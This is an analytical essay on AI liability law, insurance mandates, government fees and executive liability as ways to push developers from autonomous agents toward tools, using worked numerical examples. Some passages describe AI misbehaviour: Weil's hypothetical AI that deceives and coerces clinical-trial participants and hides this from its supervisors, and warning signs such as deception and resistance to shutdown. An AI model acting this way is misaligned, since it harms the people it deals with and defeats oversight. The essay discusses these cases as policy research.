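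A company's owners lose its market value in a disaster, and the prospect of that loss can deter them even if the value isn't available to pay damages. Trout criticises the standard model for ignoring future profits, a serious omission for companies like OpenAI. Suppose the invented firm is worth $400bn and a catastrophe would itself destroy $300bn of that. The owners would then count an average loss of $3bn even if they owed nothing for the catastrophe. After this loss and payments for ordinary harm, the agent would net $6bn, compared with $5.8bn for the tool. If a court could also take the remaining $100bn, the agent's net would fall to $5bn and the firm would build the tool instead.

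If the catastrophe would destroy the whole $400bn, however, the firm would build the tool even without liability. Liability for the catastrophe would add no incentive, because a court could take only the value that survived it.

This may explain Trout's guess that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash to cover an accident. Both already have much more than that to lose. If the prospect of losing a company worth hundreds of billions doesn't make its managers cautious, a larger judgment against it probably won't either, unless they are misjudging the risk.

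Shareholders, including parent companies, normally don't have to pay a company's debts. Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, has far more to lose than an independent laboratory, but victims couldn't automatically collect from it. If a rich company put its agents in a thinly funded subsidiary, victims might be able to collect only what the subsidiary owned, unless they could show that the parent was itself at fault or persuade a court to make an exception, known as piercing the corporate veil. Aguirre's scheme would also make the companies that host a model liable. These could include Amazon or Microsoft, which supply computing power to several leading developers.

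The cap is much lower for start-ups. In mid-2025 Trout valued the French developer Mistral at about $6bn. A firm worth that much would face an expected liability of only $0.06bn for the catastrophe, compared with $5bn for a firm that could pay in full. Under the same law, the start-up would therefore build the hypothetical agent that the richer firm would give up.

Open-weight developers, rich or poor, publish their models for anyone to download and run, which creates two further difficulties for victims. Someone with almost no assets can turn a downloaded model into an agent, and victims may struggle to prove which model did the damage. Ramakrishnan notes that a company running its model on its own servers can log how people use it, while an open-weight developer usually can't. He warns that this gives developers a perverse reason to prefer open release, because victims can't collect damages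 unless they can prove which model harmed them.

### Moving the danger to smaller firms

If poorer firms have less to lose from liability, stricter rules may change who does dangerous work without reducing the amount of it. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) study this in industries where workers' exposure to a hazard causes disease many years later. A large company can leave the hazardous stage of production to a separate small corporation, which may no longer exist when the workers fall ill.

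Ringleb and Wiggins ran a regression on the rate at which small firms entered American industries between 1967 and 1980. American liability rules changed in the early 1970s, giving companies more reason to spin off hazardous work. Ringleb and Wiggins link the change to substantial shifts in how often small corporations entered risky sectors, and suggest that companies were divesting to protect their assets. Trout cites the study, along with Judson Boomhower's later work on oil and gas drilling, as strong evidence that companies respond to the limit on what they can lose.

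The study is weaker evidence for deliberate avoidance than for a change in who does the work. Stricter liability raises costs and can reshape an industry even if every firm can pay its debts, so small firms might enter for reasons unrelated to bankruptcy. Counting new firms also doesn't show how many took over work that a large company had given up.

AI companies would have a similar incentive under graded liability, and an obvious way to divide their business. A company could keep its tools, which carry lighter liability, and move its agents into a separate corporation with few assets. But AI companies may not have the long delay that helped industrial companies, because an AI agent could do its damage within days. Training a frontier model also costs far more than a small firm can usually raise, so this hazardous stage is harder to hand over than a job in a chemical plant.

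Running the agents is much easier to hand over to another firm. A small company could license a model from a large developer, rent computing power and sell the agent under its own name. The developer would still be liable under Aguirre's rule because it created the model. If only the operator were liable, victims could collect no more than the small company had, and the developer could go on training agents.

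## How firms weigh unlikely catastrophes

A firm rich enough to pay $500bn in damages may still build the agent, because it acts on its own estimate of the risk, which may be too low. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1%, but the hypothetical firm estimates it at q. Under strict liability, the firm expects to net 9 − 500q billion dollars from the agent and $5.8bn from the tool, so it builds the agent if its estimate is below 0.64%. An honest engineer could easily mistake a 1% risk for a 0.6% one.

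Higher damages can offset a firm's low estimate of the risk, but only up to what the firm can pay. If courts awarded double the harm and the firm could pay $1tn, it would choose the tool if it put the probability of catastrophe above 0.32%. To set the multiple, though, a legislature would have to guess how far developers underestimate the risk, and no multiple would influence a firm that thinks the catastrophe is impossible.

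### Why estimates may be too low

Carmakers can estimate the cost of crashes from a long record of claims. No AI agent has caused a $500bn catastrophe, but developers can learn little from that about a 1% risk. If they launched 50 agents, each with an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, there would be about a 60% chance that none caused one. If each agent's risk were only 0.5%, that chance would be about 78%, so 50 safe launches would hardly help distinguish the two risks. Developers would need about 470 launches without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk per agent was below 0.64%.

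Without a record, firms have to rely on expert opinion, and experts disagree. Ramakrishnan points out that some of the most severe risks, such as AI systems that evade human control, are still poorly understood. The AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) discusses whether such disagreement would make liability ineffective. The answer depends largely on how a firm handles conflicting advice. Suppose three advisers put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and two put it at 2.5%. A firm that weights them equally gets an average of about 1% and builds the tool, while a firm that goes with the majority puts the expected cost of catastrophe at only $0.05bn and builds the agent.

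Even if firms are unbiased on average, the optimistic ones are more likely to build agents. Suppose five firms estimate the same agent's risk at 0.3%, 0.6%, 1%, 1.4% and 1.7%, and the true risk is their average, 1%. If the two firms with the lowest estimates build the agent, the public bears a risk that both firms underestimated.

Liability rules may also affect whose estimate of a risk counts inside a company. Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to reduce the influence of lawyers and compliance staff, who could no longer argue that good practice protects the company from paying. Businesspeople and programmers would then make more decisions, and he thinks they may be less sensitive to the risks. This is conjecture, and a company facing a possible $500bn bill might instead give its risk staff more say.

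### Managers' own incentives

Even if a company can pay $500bn, its managers can't pay that much themselves. Suppose the invented firm's chief executive gets a bonus of 0.1% of profit after payments for ordinary harm. Her bonus is $9m if the firm builds the agent and $5.8m if it builds the tool. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, she gives up the extra $3.2m only if she would lose more than $320m in pay, shares and reputation in a catastrophe. A founder with billions of dollars in company stock has that much to lose, but a salaried executive may not.

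Bajtelsmit and Thistle, in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, cite research by Black, Cheffins and Klausner that found only thirteen cases in 25 years in which outside directors paid damages out of their own pockets. Outside directors sit on the board but don't manage the company, so the figure doesn't cover chief executives. But it suggests that the personal liability Aguirre proposes would have little effect if companies could insure their executives against it.

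Managers may also expect to leave before anything goes wrong. Suppose the agent's 1% risk spreads evenly over ten years and the chief executive plans to stay for four. She then expects a 0.4% chance of catastrophe during her tenure, or $2bn of expected damages. If the agent's profits also arrived evenly over ten years, she would see only 40% of them, so her preference wouldn't change. A short tenure favours the agent if the rewards come before the risk. That can happen when she is paid largely in shares, because their price may rise as soon as investors expect the profits. Investors could also mark the shares down for the risk, but they have no better record of losses to work from than she does.

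### Catastrophes after which no court would collect

A firm could estimate the risk correctly, have managers who intend to stay for decades, and still ignore part of that risk. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) warns that some harms would be so large that nobody could enforce a judgment for them in practice. In the extreme case, the catastrophe would destroy the courts or kill the people who might have sued. If such events made up 0.4 percentage points of the 1% risk, the firm would expect to pay only for the other 0.6 points, or $3bn. The agent would then net $6bn, so the firm would build it.

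Weil wants courts to discourage such risks by punishing firms for smaller accidents that arise from the same danger. He acknowledges that this fails if no smaller accidents happen before the catastrophe.

### Reasons not to investigate

A firm could correct a low estimate of a risk by studying it. Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages this because the findings can become evidence against the firm. A test report might help a victim prove that an agent caused the harm. It might also show that the firm knew about the danger, which could expose the firm to punitive damages, awarded on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. Firms already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products, and Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits strengthen those reasons.

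Something similar happens in cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on over sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. It found that lawyers hired after a cyberattack often tell investigators not to recommend better defences, and increasingly tell them not to write a final report at all. The lawyers want to keep damaging documents from plaintiffs and regulators, but the company may fail to learn from the attack. This is good evidence that fear of lawsuits can suppress written findings, but weaker evidence about tests before an AI system's release, when nobody has yet been harmed and a lawsuit is less certain.

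In theory, liability can also encourage people to investigate risks. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) found that strict liability leads people to gather the amount of information that is best for society, because they bear the full cost of acting in ignorance.

Suppose the firm in the invented example thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% and a 10% chance that it is 1.8%. Its average estimate is 0.36%, so without further study it builds the agent and expects to net $7.2bn. If a study revealed the true risk, the firm would build the agent and net $8bn at 0.2%, or switch to the tool and net $5.8bn at 1.8%. On average it would net $7.78bn, so the study is worth $0.58bn to the firm.

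Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem in practice. Evidence that a company knew about a danger can still lead to punitive damages and larger jury awards for pain and suffering. Evidence that its product caused the harm becomes more damaging, because victims no longer have to prove negligence as well.

If the study's files added $1bn to what the firm paid for the agent's ordinary accidents, the firm would bear that cost in the 90% of cases where it went on to build the agent. The average cost would be $0.9bn, which is more than the study is worth, so the firm would do better not to conduct it. If the files added only $0.5bn, the study would still be worth conducting.

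Insurance can weaken the incentive further. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company may prefer not to learn how dangerous its product is and to buy insurance priced for average risk. If it investigates first and finds that the product is dangerous, its insurance may cost more.

Under negligence, a firm's incentive to investigate a risk depends on what courts count as reasonable care. If they look only at a developer's safeguards, a careful firm owes nothing for a catastrophe and gains little from learning how likely one is. If they also consider whether it tested properly, a firm that failed to investigate could be held liable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that American courts could use voluntary standards to judge this, including the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, Kaplow and Shavell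 conclude that negligence can even encourage too much investigation, because a company that learns what care the law requires and takes it can avoid liability altogether.

In a lawsuit against OpenAI over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, his estate alleges that a chatbot encouraged him to kill himself. Ramakrishnan reports that OpenAI defends itself by citing its testing of the model, GPT-4o, and the safety scorecard it published. The complaint alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Because testing can help a developer in court and a lack of testing can hurt it, developers have good reason to run the tests a jury would expect. They have much less reason to look for dangers that nobody else has thought of, and a new kind of catastrophe is likely to be one of these.

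### Disclosure duties and system cards

Legislators can require companies to disclose what they know. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report their safeguards and the risks of their technology. But *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that the law caps penalties at $1m. By comparison, the firm in the example with $1bn of extra damages gained $320m on average by not investigating.

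A duty to disclose findings can also discourage companies from investigating. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. More companies investigate when disclosure is voluntary, because they can publicise good results and withhold bad ones. Either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the benefit of the extra information companies gather under voluntary disclosure outweighs the harm from the bad results they withhold.

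The same holds under negligence in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference, because buyers know they will receive compensation and so don't need to know the risk. But the model covers only harm to buyers. When an AI agent harms strangers, a developer may worry more about how regulators and plaintiffs will use its findings than about losing customers.

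AI developers already publish many of their findings, often in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. This counts against the strongest version of Ramakrishnan's argument, that liability silences developers. He quotes Anthropic's announcement that one of its models had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. But such an announcement also advertises the model's abilities, while evidence that an agent deceives its users has less commercial appeal. Developers have published that kind of evidence too, but outsiders can't learn much from a system card about tests the developer chose not to run.

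To discourage developers from staying ignorant of risks, Ramakrishnan suggests that they pay extra damages if they failed to look for harm or to hire independent evaluators, and that their executives could be personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that this would be enough, and concludes that the law must require investigation and let independent experts check it. The safety cases in Aguirre's scheme would also reward some investigation, but less so for a developer already committed to a powerful, general agent. Such a developer could escape strict liability only by showing that the agent is safe.

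### Risks that firms may overestimate

Fear of juries could make companies too cautious. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the economist Kip Viscusi (2000) presented a car accident case to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They were more likely to favour punitive damages if the carmaker had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the risk. In *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002), mock jurors also failed to follow instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards. Other experiments suggest that jurors who know a decision ended in an accident overestimate how risky it looked at the time.

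A developer that calculated a 1% chance of catastrophe and went ahead would probably look callous to such a jury. A developer that expected double damages would choose the tool even if it believed the risk was only 0.4%, so its fear of the jury would make up for its low estimate. But that fear also gives it a reason not to write the calculation down.

Viscusi (1998) observes in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* that large punitive awards worry companies, partly because they are hard to predict. Yet when he compared American states with and without punitive damages, he found no significant difference in accident rates, chemical spills or several other measures of risk. This suggests that companies can fear punitive damages without becoming much safer. The comparison doesn't rule out an effect from liability in general, because companies in both groups of states still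 owed ordinary damages.

Bad publicity may matter more. Ramakrishnan cites research which found that the damage litigation does to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it loses. Suppose the invented firm puts the chance of catastrophe at only 0.3% and expects to net $7.5bn from the agent and $5.8bn from the tool. If bad publicity from ordinary accidents cost it 2.5 times the harm they did, those figures would fall to $5bn and $5.3bn, so it would build the tool.

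Publicity pushes firms toward tools only if agents attract more of it than tools do. Many of the early lawsuits that Ramakrishnan discusses allege that chatbots contributed to suicides or killings through what they told users. A developer that overreacted to those cases might make its chatbots safer, or it might move staff from chatbots to agents that do office work and rarely talk to vulnerable people.

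## Ways to make firms face harm they could not pay for

With $50bn of assets, the hypothetical firm ignores $4.5bn of the expected harm from a catastrophe, so it nets $8.5bn from the agent and $5.8bn from the tool. To make the firm choose the tool, a remedy must raise the agent's expected cost by over $2.7bn more than the tool's. Courts could do this by making the firm pay for smaller accidents that happen before a catastrophe. Other proposals would involve an insurer, the government, rival firms or the firm's executives.

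### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants courts to award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. If a jury decides that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1tn catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is $2bn. Split among the participants, that gives each $20m in punitive damages on top of compensation.

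Suppose the hypothetical agent has a separate 10% chance of a near miss like this. The firm would choose the tool if damages for a near miss exceeded $27bn. Damages of $45bn, which the firm could still pay, would make it bear the full $4.5bn of expected harm that it otherwise ignores.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one plaintiff's share, S:

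S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is all the harm that the developer could expect its system to do and could pay for.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they reduce it by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure over all the harm in CT.

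For the invented firm, N is $4.5bn. Suppose a near miss would do $2bn of harm if it happened, and $0.2bn on average. That average is a fifth of the agent's ordinary harm. Suppose also that the other four-fifths is unrelated to catastrophes. For all the near miss's victims together, CP ÷ CT is 2, EP is 1 and EA is 0.2, so they would receive $4.5bn × 2 × (1 ÷ 0.2) = $45bn.

This works only if CT is the harm the developer could expect in advance. Weil suggests that a jury could add up the harm the system actually did before its maker withdrew it. The victims would then share $4.5bn. A near miss happens only one time in ten, so this would add $0.45bn to the agent's expected cost, and the firm would still build the agent. The clinical trial example has the same weakness, since $2bn covers the whole risk only if a near miss were certain.

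Weil proposes estimating N by testing whether a system could cause each kind of catastrophe, and how likely it would be to do so if it could. He also lists warning signs such as deception, resistance to shutdown and pursuit of long-term goals. These are mostly traits of agents, so the damages would probably apply mainly to agents even if no statute mentioned autonomy.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could make such estimates consistently. He thinks the awards would give developers only a vague idea of what to fix, and that some might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risks before anything has gone wrong, while a jury has seen how the system failed. But under his own formula, the jury must not treat the accident as a reason to raise its estimate of the original risk. The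 accident can show experts which dangers to examine, but it helps them less in estimating probabilities than his reply suggests.

American law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts worried about due process hesitate to award many times the plaintiff's compensation. The participants in Weil's clinical trial would receive 200 times their compensation. If courts capped punitive damages at ten times compensation, the invented firm would pay only $20bn in punitive damages for the $2bn near miss, too little to change its choice. Weil thinks that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but a legislature can't remove a constitutional limit on the size of awards.

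Even without legal limits, the firm can't lose more than $50bn after a near miss, so an award can make it choose the tool only if the chance of a near miss is above 5.4%. With a 10% chance of a near miss, a start-up worth $6bn would have an expected loss of at most $0.6bn, so it would build the agent whatever a jury might award.

These damages do not cover catastrophes that come without warning, and Weil accepts that his approach also works badly if the cheapest way to prevent small accidents does little to prevent large ones. A firm could also make warnings rarer on purpose. Suppose it spent $0.5bn on filters that cut the chance of a near miss from 10% to 2% but left the chance of catastrophe at 1%. Weil's formula would raise the award to $225bn to make up for the rarer near misses, but the firm could still pay only $50bn. Its expected punitive damages would fall from $4.5bn to $1bn, and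 the agent would net the firm about $7bn.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil also wants the law to require liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself would be unable to release its model.

Insurance makes a firm pay for a possible catastrophe in advance. At a fair price, each $1bn of cover against the invented catastrophe costs $10m. The firm would prefer the tool only if it had more than $270bn of cover on top of its own $50bn. Trout considers $20bn the most that commercial insurers could provide, and that much cover would cost the firm only $200m.

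Insurers would charge more than the fair price for such an unfamiliar risk. After talking to some of them, Trout expects them to charge about 6% to 10% of the policy limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and expects a lack of insurers willing to cover much more than $500m. Even if a firm could buy $20bn of cover at 10%, the $2bn premium would not be enough to make it switch. If compulsory insurance stopped the agent, it would more likely be because nobody would insure it than because the premium made it unprofitable.

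Compulsory cover can have a large effect on small firms. In 2001 Texas extended a bonding requirement to all its oil and gas producers. They had to deposit money with the state or pay an insurer to cover environmental costs if they went bankrupt. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the change to measure how much the prospect of bankruptcy had affected the industry. Each producer had to comply at its next annual licence renewal, and the renewal date depended on when it had first applied. Firms therefore came under the rule at different times for reasons unrelated to safety, which helps to separate the rule's effect from that of, say, a change in the price of oil.

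An earlier version of the study, in Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), found that the rule immediately drove about 6% of producers out of business, raising the usual rate of exit by almost 70%. The producers that closed were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. Among the survivors, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% didn't change theirs. Well blowouts became less common. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations of water protection rules fell among small drillers but not among large ones.

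This is strong evidence that firms behave differently once bankruptcy no longer shields them, but weaker evidence that liability can steer them toward a different kind of product. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, which were also drilling for oil and gas. Like the large drillers, leading AI developers can already pay for ordinary accidents. Only enormous harm would leave them unable to pay, as the small drillers were, and no private insurer could cover harm that large.

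Firms can also pass on their liabilities by selling assets. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, examines sales of oil and gas wells, which owners are supposed to seal when production ends. NBER's summary of the study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that idle wells that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely than others to have been sealed five years later. The results were especially poor for wells that went to small firms. Some wells may have been sold simply because the buyer could run them more cheaply. But an AI developer could escape liability by selling an ageing agent to a company with few assets, unless the law kept the original developer liable.

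Insurance can also make firms more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions. Boomhower's dissertation explains that such an insurer will reward precautions with lower premiums. If the insurer can't observe them, the premium works like a tax, which keeps some firms out of the business but doesn't make the rest more careful. A tax on agents might be enough to steer firms toward tools, provided it didn't also apply to tools.

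A law could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout reads Shavell's 2005 article and a later one by Chulyoung Kim and Paul Koh as giving conflicting advice on whether to require assets or insurance. Asset requirements might work better when a firm mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance when it mainly controls the accident's size. For frontier AI, Trout prefers insurance from outside insurers. He would not let the largest developers insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, because these would do little to correct the parent's overconfidence or its haste to beat competitors.

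He proposes requiring a few leading developers to carry at least $2bn of cover for specific catastrophes, with no exclusions for attacks on infrastructure or for biological weapons. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool if the developers didn't. His model is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

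Even if the premium were 10% of the coverage limit, $2bn of cover would cost the hypothetical firm only $0.2bn. So Trout's mandate would work mainly through inspections and safety research, which could make agents safer but would hardly make tools more attractive. His employer, an AI insurer, might benefit from such a mandate.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Trout concedes that pricing would be difficult, but replies that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and where customers use its products, can discourage it from doing too much of a dangerous activity. This answers the objection if the aim is only to reduce the amount of AI, but to shift firms from agents to tools, insurers would also have to base premiums on how autonomous a system is, because premiums based on size apply to agents and tools alike.

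Insurers have been reluctant to take on these risks voluntarily. In late 2025 Trout reported that they were adding more AI exclusions to their policies, and that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Very few policies explicitly covered AI-specific harm, although this was beginning to change. Insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the losses seen so far, such as those from chatbots' false statements. But those policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which many AI catastrophe scenarios involve.

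### The government as insurer

Private insurers can't cover the largest catastrophes, so Trout has also proposed that the government insure them. Developers would pay the government a compulsory fee for each large training run, and the money could help fund safety research.

Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks in regular surveys. The government would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. In theory, people then do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees, so the government could leave out a firm's own answers when it calculates that firm's fee. But the method only compares experts' answers with one another, so if most experts underestimate a new danger, the fee will be too low.

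Trout's scheme partly addresses an objection Weil raises to copying nuclear law. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited nuclear operators' liability and left the public to bear the risk of harm above the limit. Weil wants AI developers to bear the equivalent risk from AI. Under Trout's scheme, they would pay for that risk in advance, if the government set the fee correctly.

Trout recommends a fee based on computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. With a fee of $4.5bn for the agent, the invented firm would switch to the tool only if the tool needed less than 40% as much computing power, which would reduce the fee in proportion. That is far from certain, because a tool can be a very large model.

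He criticises the fee that American nuclear operators used to pay. It depended only on a plant's maximum power, so it can't have encouraged them to be more careful about anything except the size of the plant they designed. That defect would matter less for steering firms from agents toward tools. A fee based on an AI system's autonomy might not make a firm more careful, but the firm would have to consider it when deciding what to build. The government would choose the survey questions, so it could ask experts how risk depends on autonomy as well as on computing power.

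### Making rivals pay

Friedman would make the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible firm couldn't. Each rival's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman hopes that firms would then watch one another and share safety tools.

A firm whose agent caused a catastrophe would still lose only what it owned, but every firm would also have to help pay for its rivals' catastrophes. Suppose ten firms with $50bn each all build the invented agent. A catastrophe caused by any one of them would take everything all ten own. Each firm's expected liability for catastrophes is therefore $5bn, the same as if it could pay in full for its own catastrophes.

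If shares depend on computing power and revenue, a firm that switches to the tool may still have to pay for its rivals' agents, so it has little reason to switch. If toolmakers are exempt, the first firm to switch saves $5bn. But each switch leaves one fewer agent whose harm the remaining firms might have to pay for. Once four firms have switched, the other six expect to owe only $3bn each. Each nets $6bn from the agent and keeps building it. Victims of a catastrophe could now collect no more than $300bn.

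Firms may also rely on others to monitor their rivals. With ten firms building agents, halving one firm's risk would save each of the other nine $0.25bn, or $2.25bn in total. If the monitoring needed to do this cost $1bn, it would be worthwhile for the nine together but not for any one of them alone.

Friedman suggests that firms could overcome such problems by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, or by forming a mutual insurer. He would exempt these agreements from antitrust law if necessary. But rivals that meet to discuss safety could also agree to keep prices high, or set standards that start-ups can't afford to meet. An agreement to build fewer agents would please supporters of steering, but it could also let a cartel limit supply.

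Friedman would normally make the responsible firm spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything. He also considers lower thresholds, in case a firm is too useful to lose. If rivals started paying after the first $20bn, the hypothetical firm would count only $0.2bn for its own catastrophe, less than it does without the scheme. A catastrophe caused by one agent would also probably reduce the value of every company that sells agents, just when victims needed their money.

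### Personal liability for executives

Personal liability would reach the people who choose between the agent and the tool, even if their company went bankrupt. But the chief executive whose bonus is $3.2m larger with the agent would have to stand to lose more than $320m in a catastrophe to prefer the tool. If she has only $20m, she would need an intense fear of ruin to give up the bonus. Near misses are ten times as likely, so a penalty after them would influence her more, but it would still have to exceed $32m.

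Aguirre would limit personal liability to gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so an executive whose firm builds its agent carefully would owe nothing. His rule would encourage care but give her little reason to choose a tool instead.

Companies commonly promise to pay their executives' damages and legal costs, and they buy directors' and officers' insurance. These arrangements shift the cost from the executives back to the company and its insurer. Insurers could require better behaviour as a condition of cover, but Trout cites research by Tom Baker and Sean Griffith that found they often do little to limit corporate misconduct.

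A legislature could ban such promises and insurance for AI catastrophes. Executives would then probably want higher pay, and agent companies might end up run by the people least worried about the risk. Insurance cannot cover a prison sentence, so the criminal penalties Aguirre wants for the worst cases would be harder to avoid. But they would punish serious wrongdoing rather than the decision to build an agent.

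### Agents or all AI

The table compares the remedies, in billions of dollars, for a firm with $50bn. It assumes strict liability and fair insurance prices. For shared liability, it also assumes that nine similar rivals are building agents.

| Remedy | Agent nets | Tool nets | Firm builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 5.8 | Agent |
| $45bn of damages after a near miss | 4.0 | 5.8 | Tool |
| $20bn of compulsory insurance | 8.3 | 5.8 | Agent |
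| Government fee based on catastrophe risk | 4.0 | 5.8 | Tool |
| Government fee based on computing power, equal for both | 4.0 | 1.3 | Agent |
| Shared liability, toolmakers exempt | 4.0 | 5.8 | Tool |
| Shared liability, shares based on company size | 4.0 | 1.3 | Agent |

Damages for near misses preserve the price difference between agents and tools without requiring a definition of autonomy, because a tool that can't cause a catastrophe can't have a near miss. Government fees and shared liability preserve the difference only if the charge depends on autonomy or the risk of catastrophe. A charge based on computing power or company size can make all AI more expensive and leave the agent as the better investment. Compulsory insurance could also preserve a difference, but with the coverage private insurers can supply, that difference is too small to change the firm's choice.

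## Expected liability compared with what agents earn

The hypothetical firm would make a profit of $10bn from the agent and $6bn from the tool, so it switches to the tool only if the agent's expected liability exceeds the tool's by more than $4bn.

This threshold depends on what else the firm could sell. If its only alternative were to build nothing, it would keep the agent until the agent's expected liability passed $10bn. If the best tool earned $1bn, the agent's expected liability would have to exceed the tool's by more than $9bn. Liability can therefore steer firms more easily where good tools exist, and a government that paid for research on tools would reduce the gap in liability that the law has to create.

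### Why tools may earn much less

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen explained why he expected agents to be worth more than tools. He was answering a proposal to make AI safe by limiting it to supplying information, with people approving and carrying out every action. He argued that a company that lets an AI act by itself will outcompete one that doesn't, because people slow the system down and cost money. He also expects agents to become more intelligent, because a system that has learned to choose actions can use the same skill to choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up.

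The economic objection is strongest where a person's time is the main expense. A programming agent that works overnight replaces hours of an engineer's work, while a tool that suggests one line at a time needs the engineer at the keyboard. The objection is weaker where checking the AI's output costs much less than acting on it. A drug company about to spend $1bn on trials loses little by first having its chemists review an AI's list of candidate molecules. The point about intelligence is harder to judge, because today's agents get much of their ability from models trained to predict text, and a developer can sell the same model as a tool.

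Developers may also struggle to keep a powerful tool from becoming an agent. *Tools want to become agents* argues that an AI asked for the best plan may recommend that its owner let it carry out the plan, because the owner has nothing else as effective. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more like agents. If so, the tools whose profits come closest to those of agents may also be the most dangerous.

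### What agents earn

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October 2026 when it filed for a stock market listing. Its revenue was $4.6bn in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*) and $33.2bn in the first nine months of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). The company puts its run rate, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, at about $81bn at the end of October, based on internal data that no outsider has verified. An earlier figure of $65bn for July came from one unnamed person quoted in CNA's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

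Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Revenue Reportedly Soars Past $65B, Surpassing OpenAI's $40B* (2026) repeats an August Bloomberg report that OpenAI's revenue run rate was above $40bn. It cautions that OpenAI and Anthropic may count revenue differently.

Only part of this money comes from agents. Anthropic credits its growth partly to Claude Code, a programming agent, and Claude Cowork, which does other office work, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Most of its revenue comes from usage charges, and it told investors that its agents use more computing power than its other products. Agents therefore probably bring in most of the revenue, and $60bn of the $81bn is a reasonable working assumption.

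The revenue that tools would earn in place of agents is even less certain. Businesses pay an average of less than $75 a month for each employee who uses Claude for work other than coding, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Ten million such users would bring in at most $9bn a year, a small fraction of $60bn. But some of those employees run agents too, and a specialised tool for chemists or radiologists could sell for much more than a general office subscription.

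### What developers have paid so far

Anthropic's loss for 2025 included $1.5bn to settle *Bartz*, a class action by authors who accused it of copying pirated books. The settlement equalled about a third of that year's revenue, but a week's revenue at the October 2026 run rate.

The settlement adds nothing to the liability gap, because a tool trained on the same books would have cost the company just as much. Lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly harmed their users may narrow the gap, since many of those chatbots are closer to tools. But *Bartz* shows how a law can turn many small injuries into a large liability. American copyright law lets owners claim a set sum for each work without proving what they lost. A legislature could likewise set a sum for each computer system that an agent breaks into.

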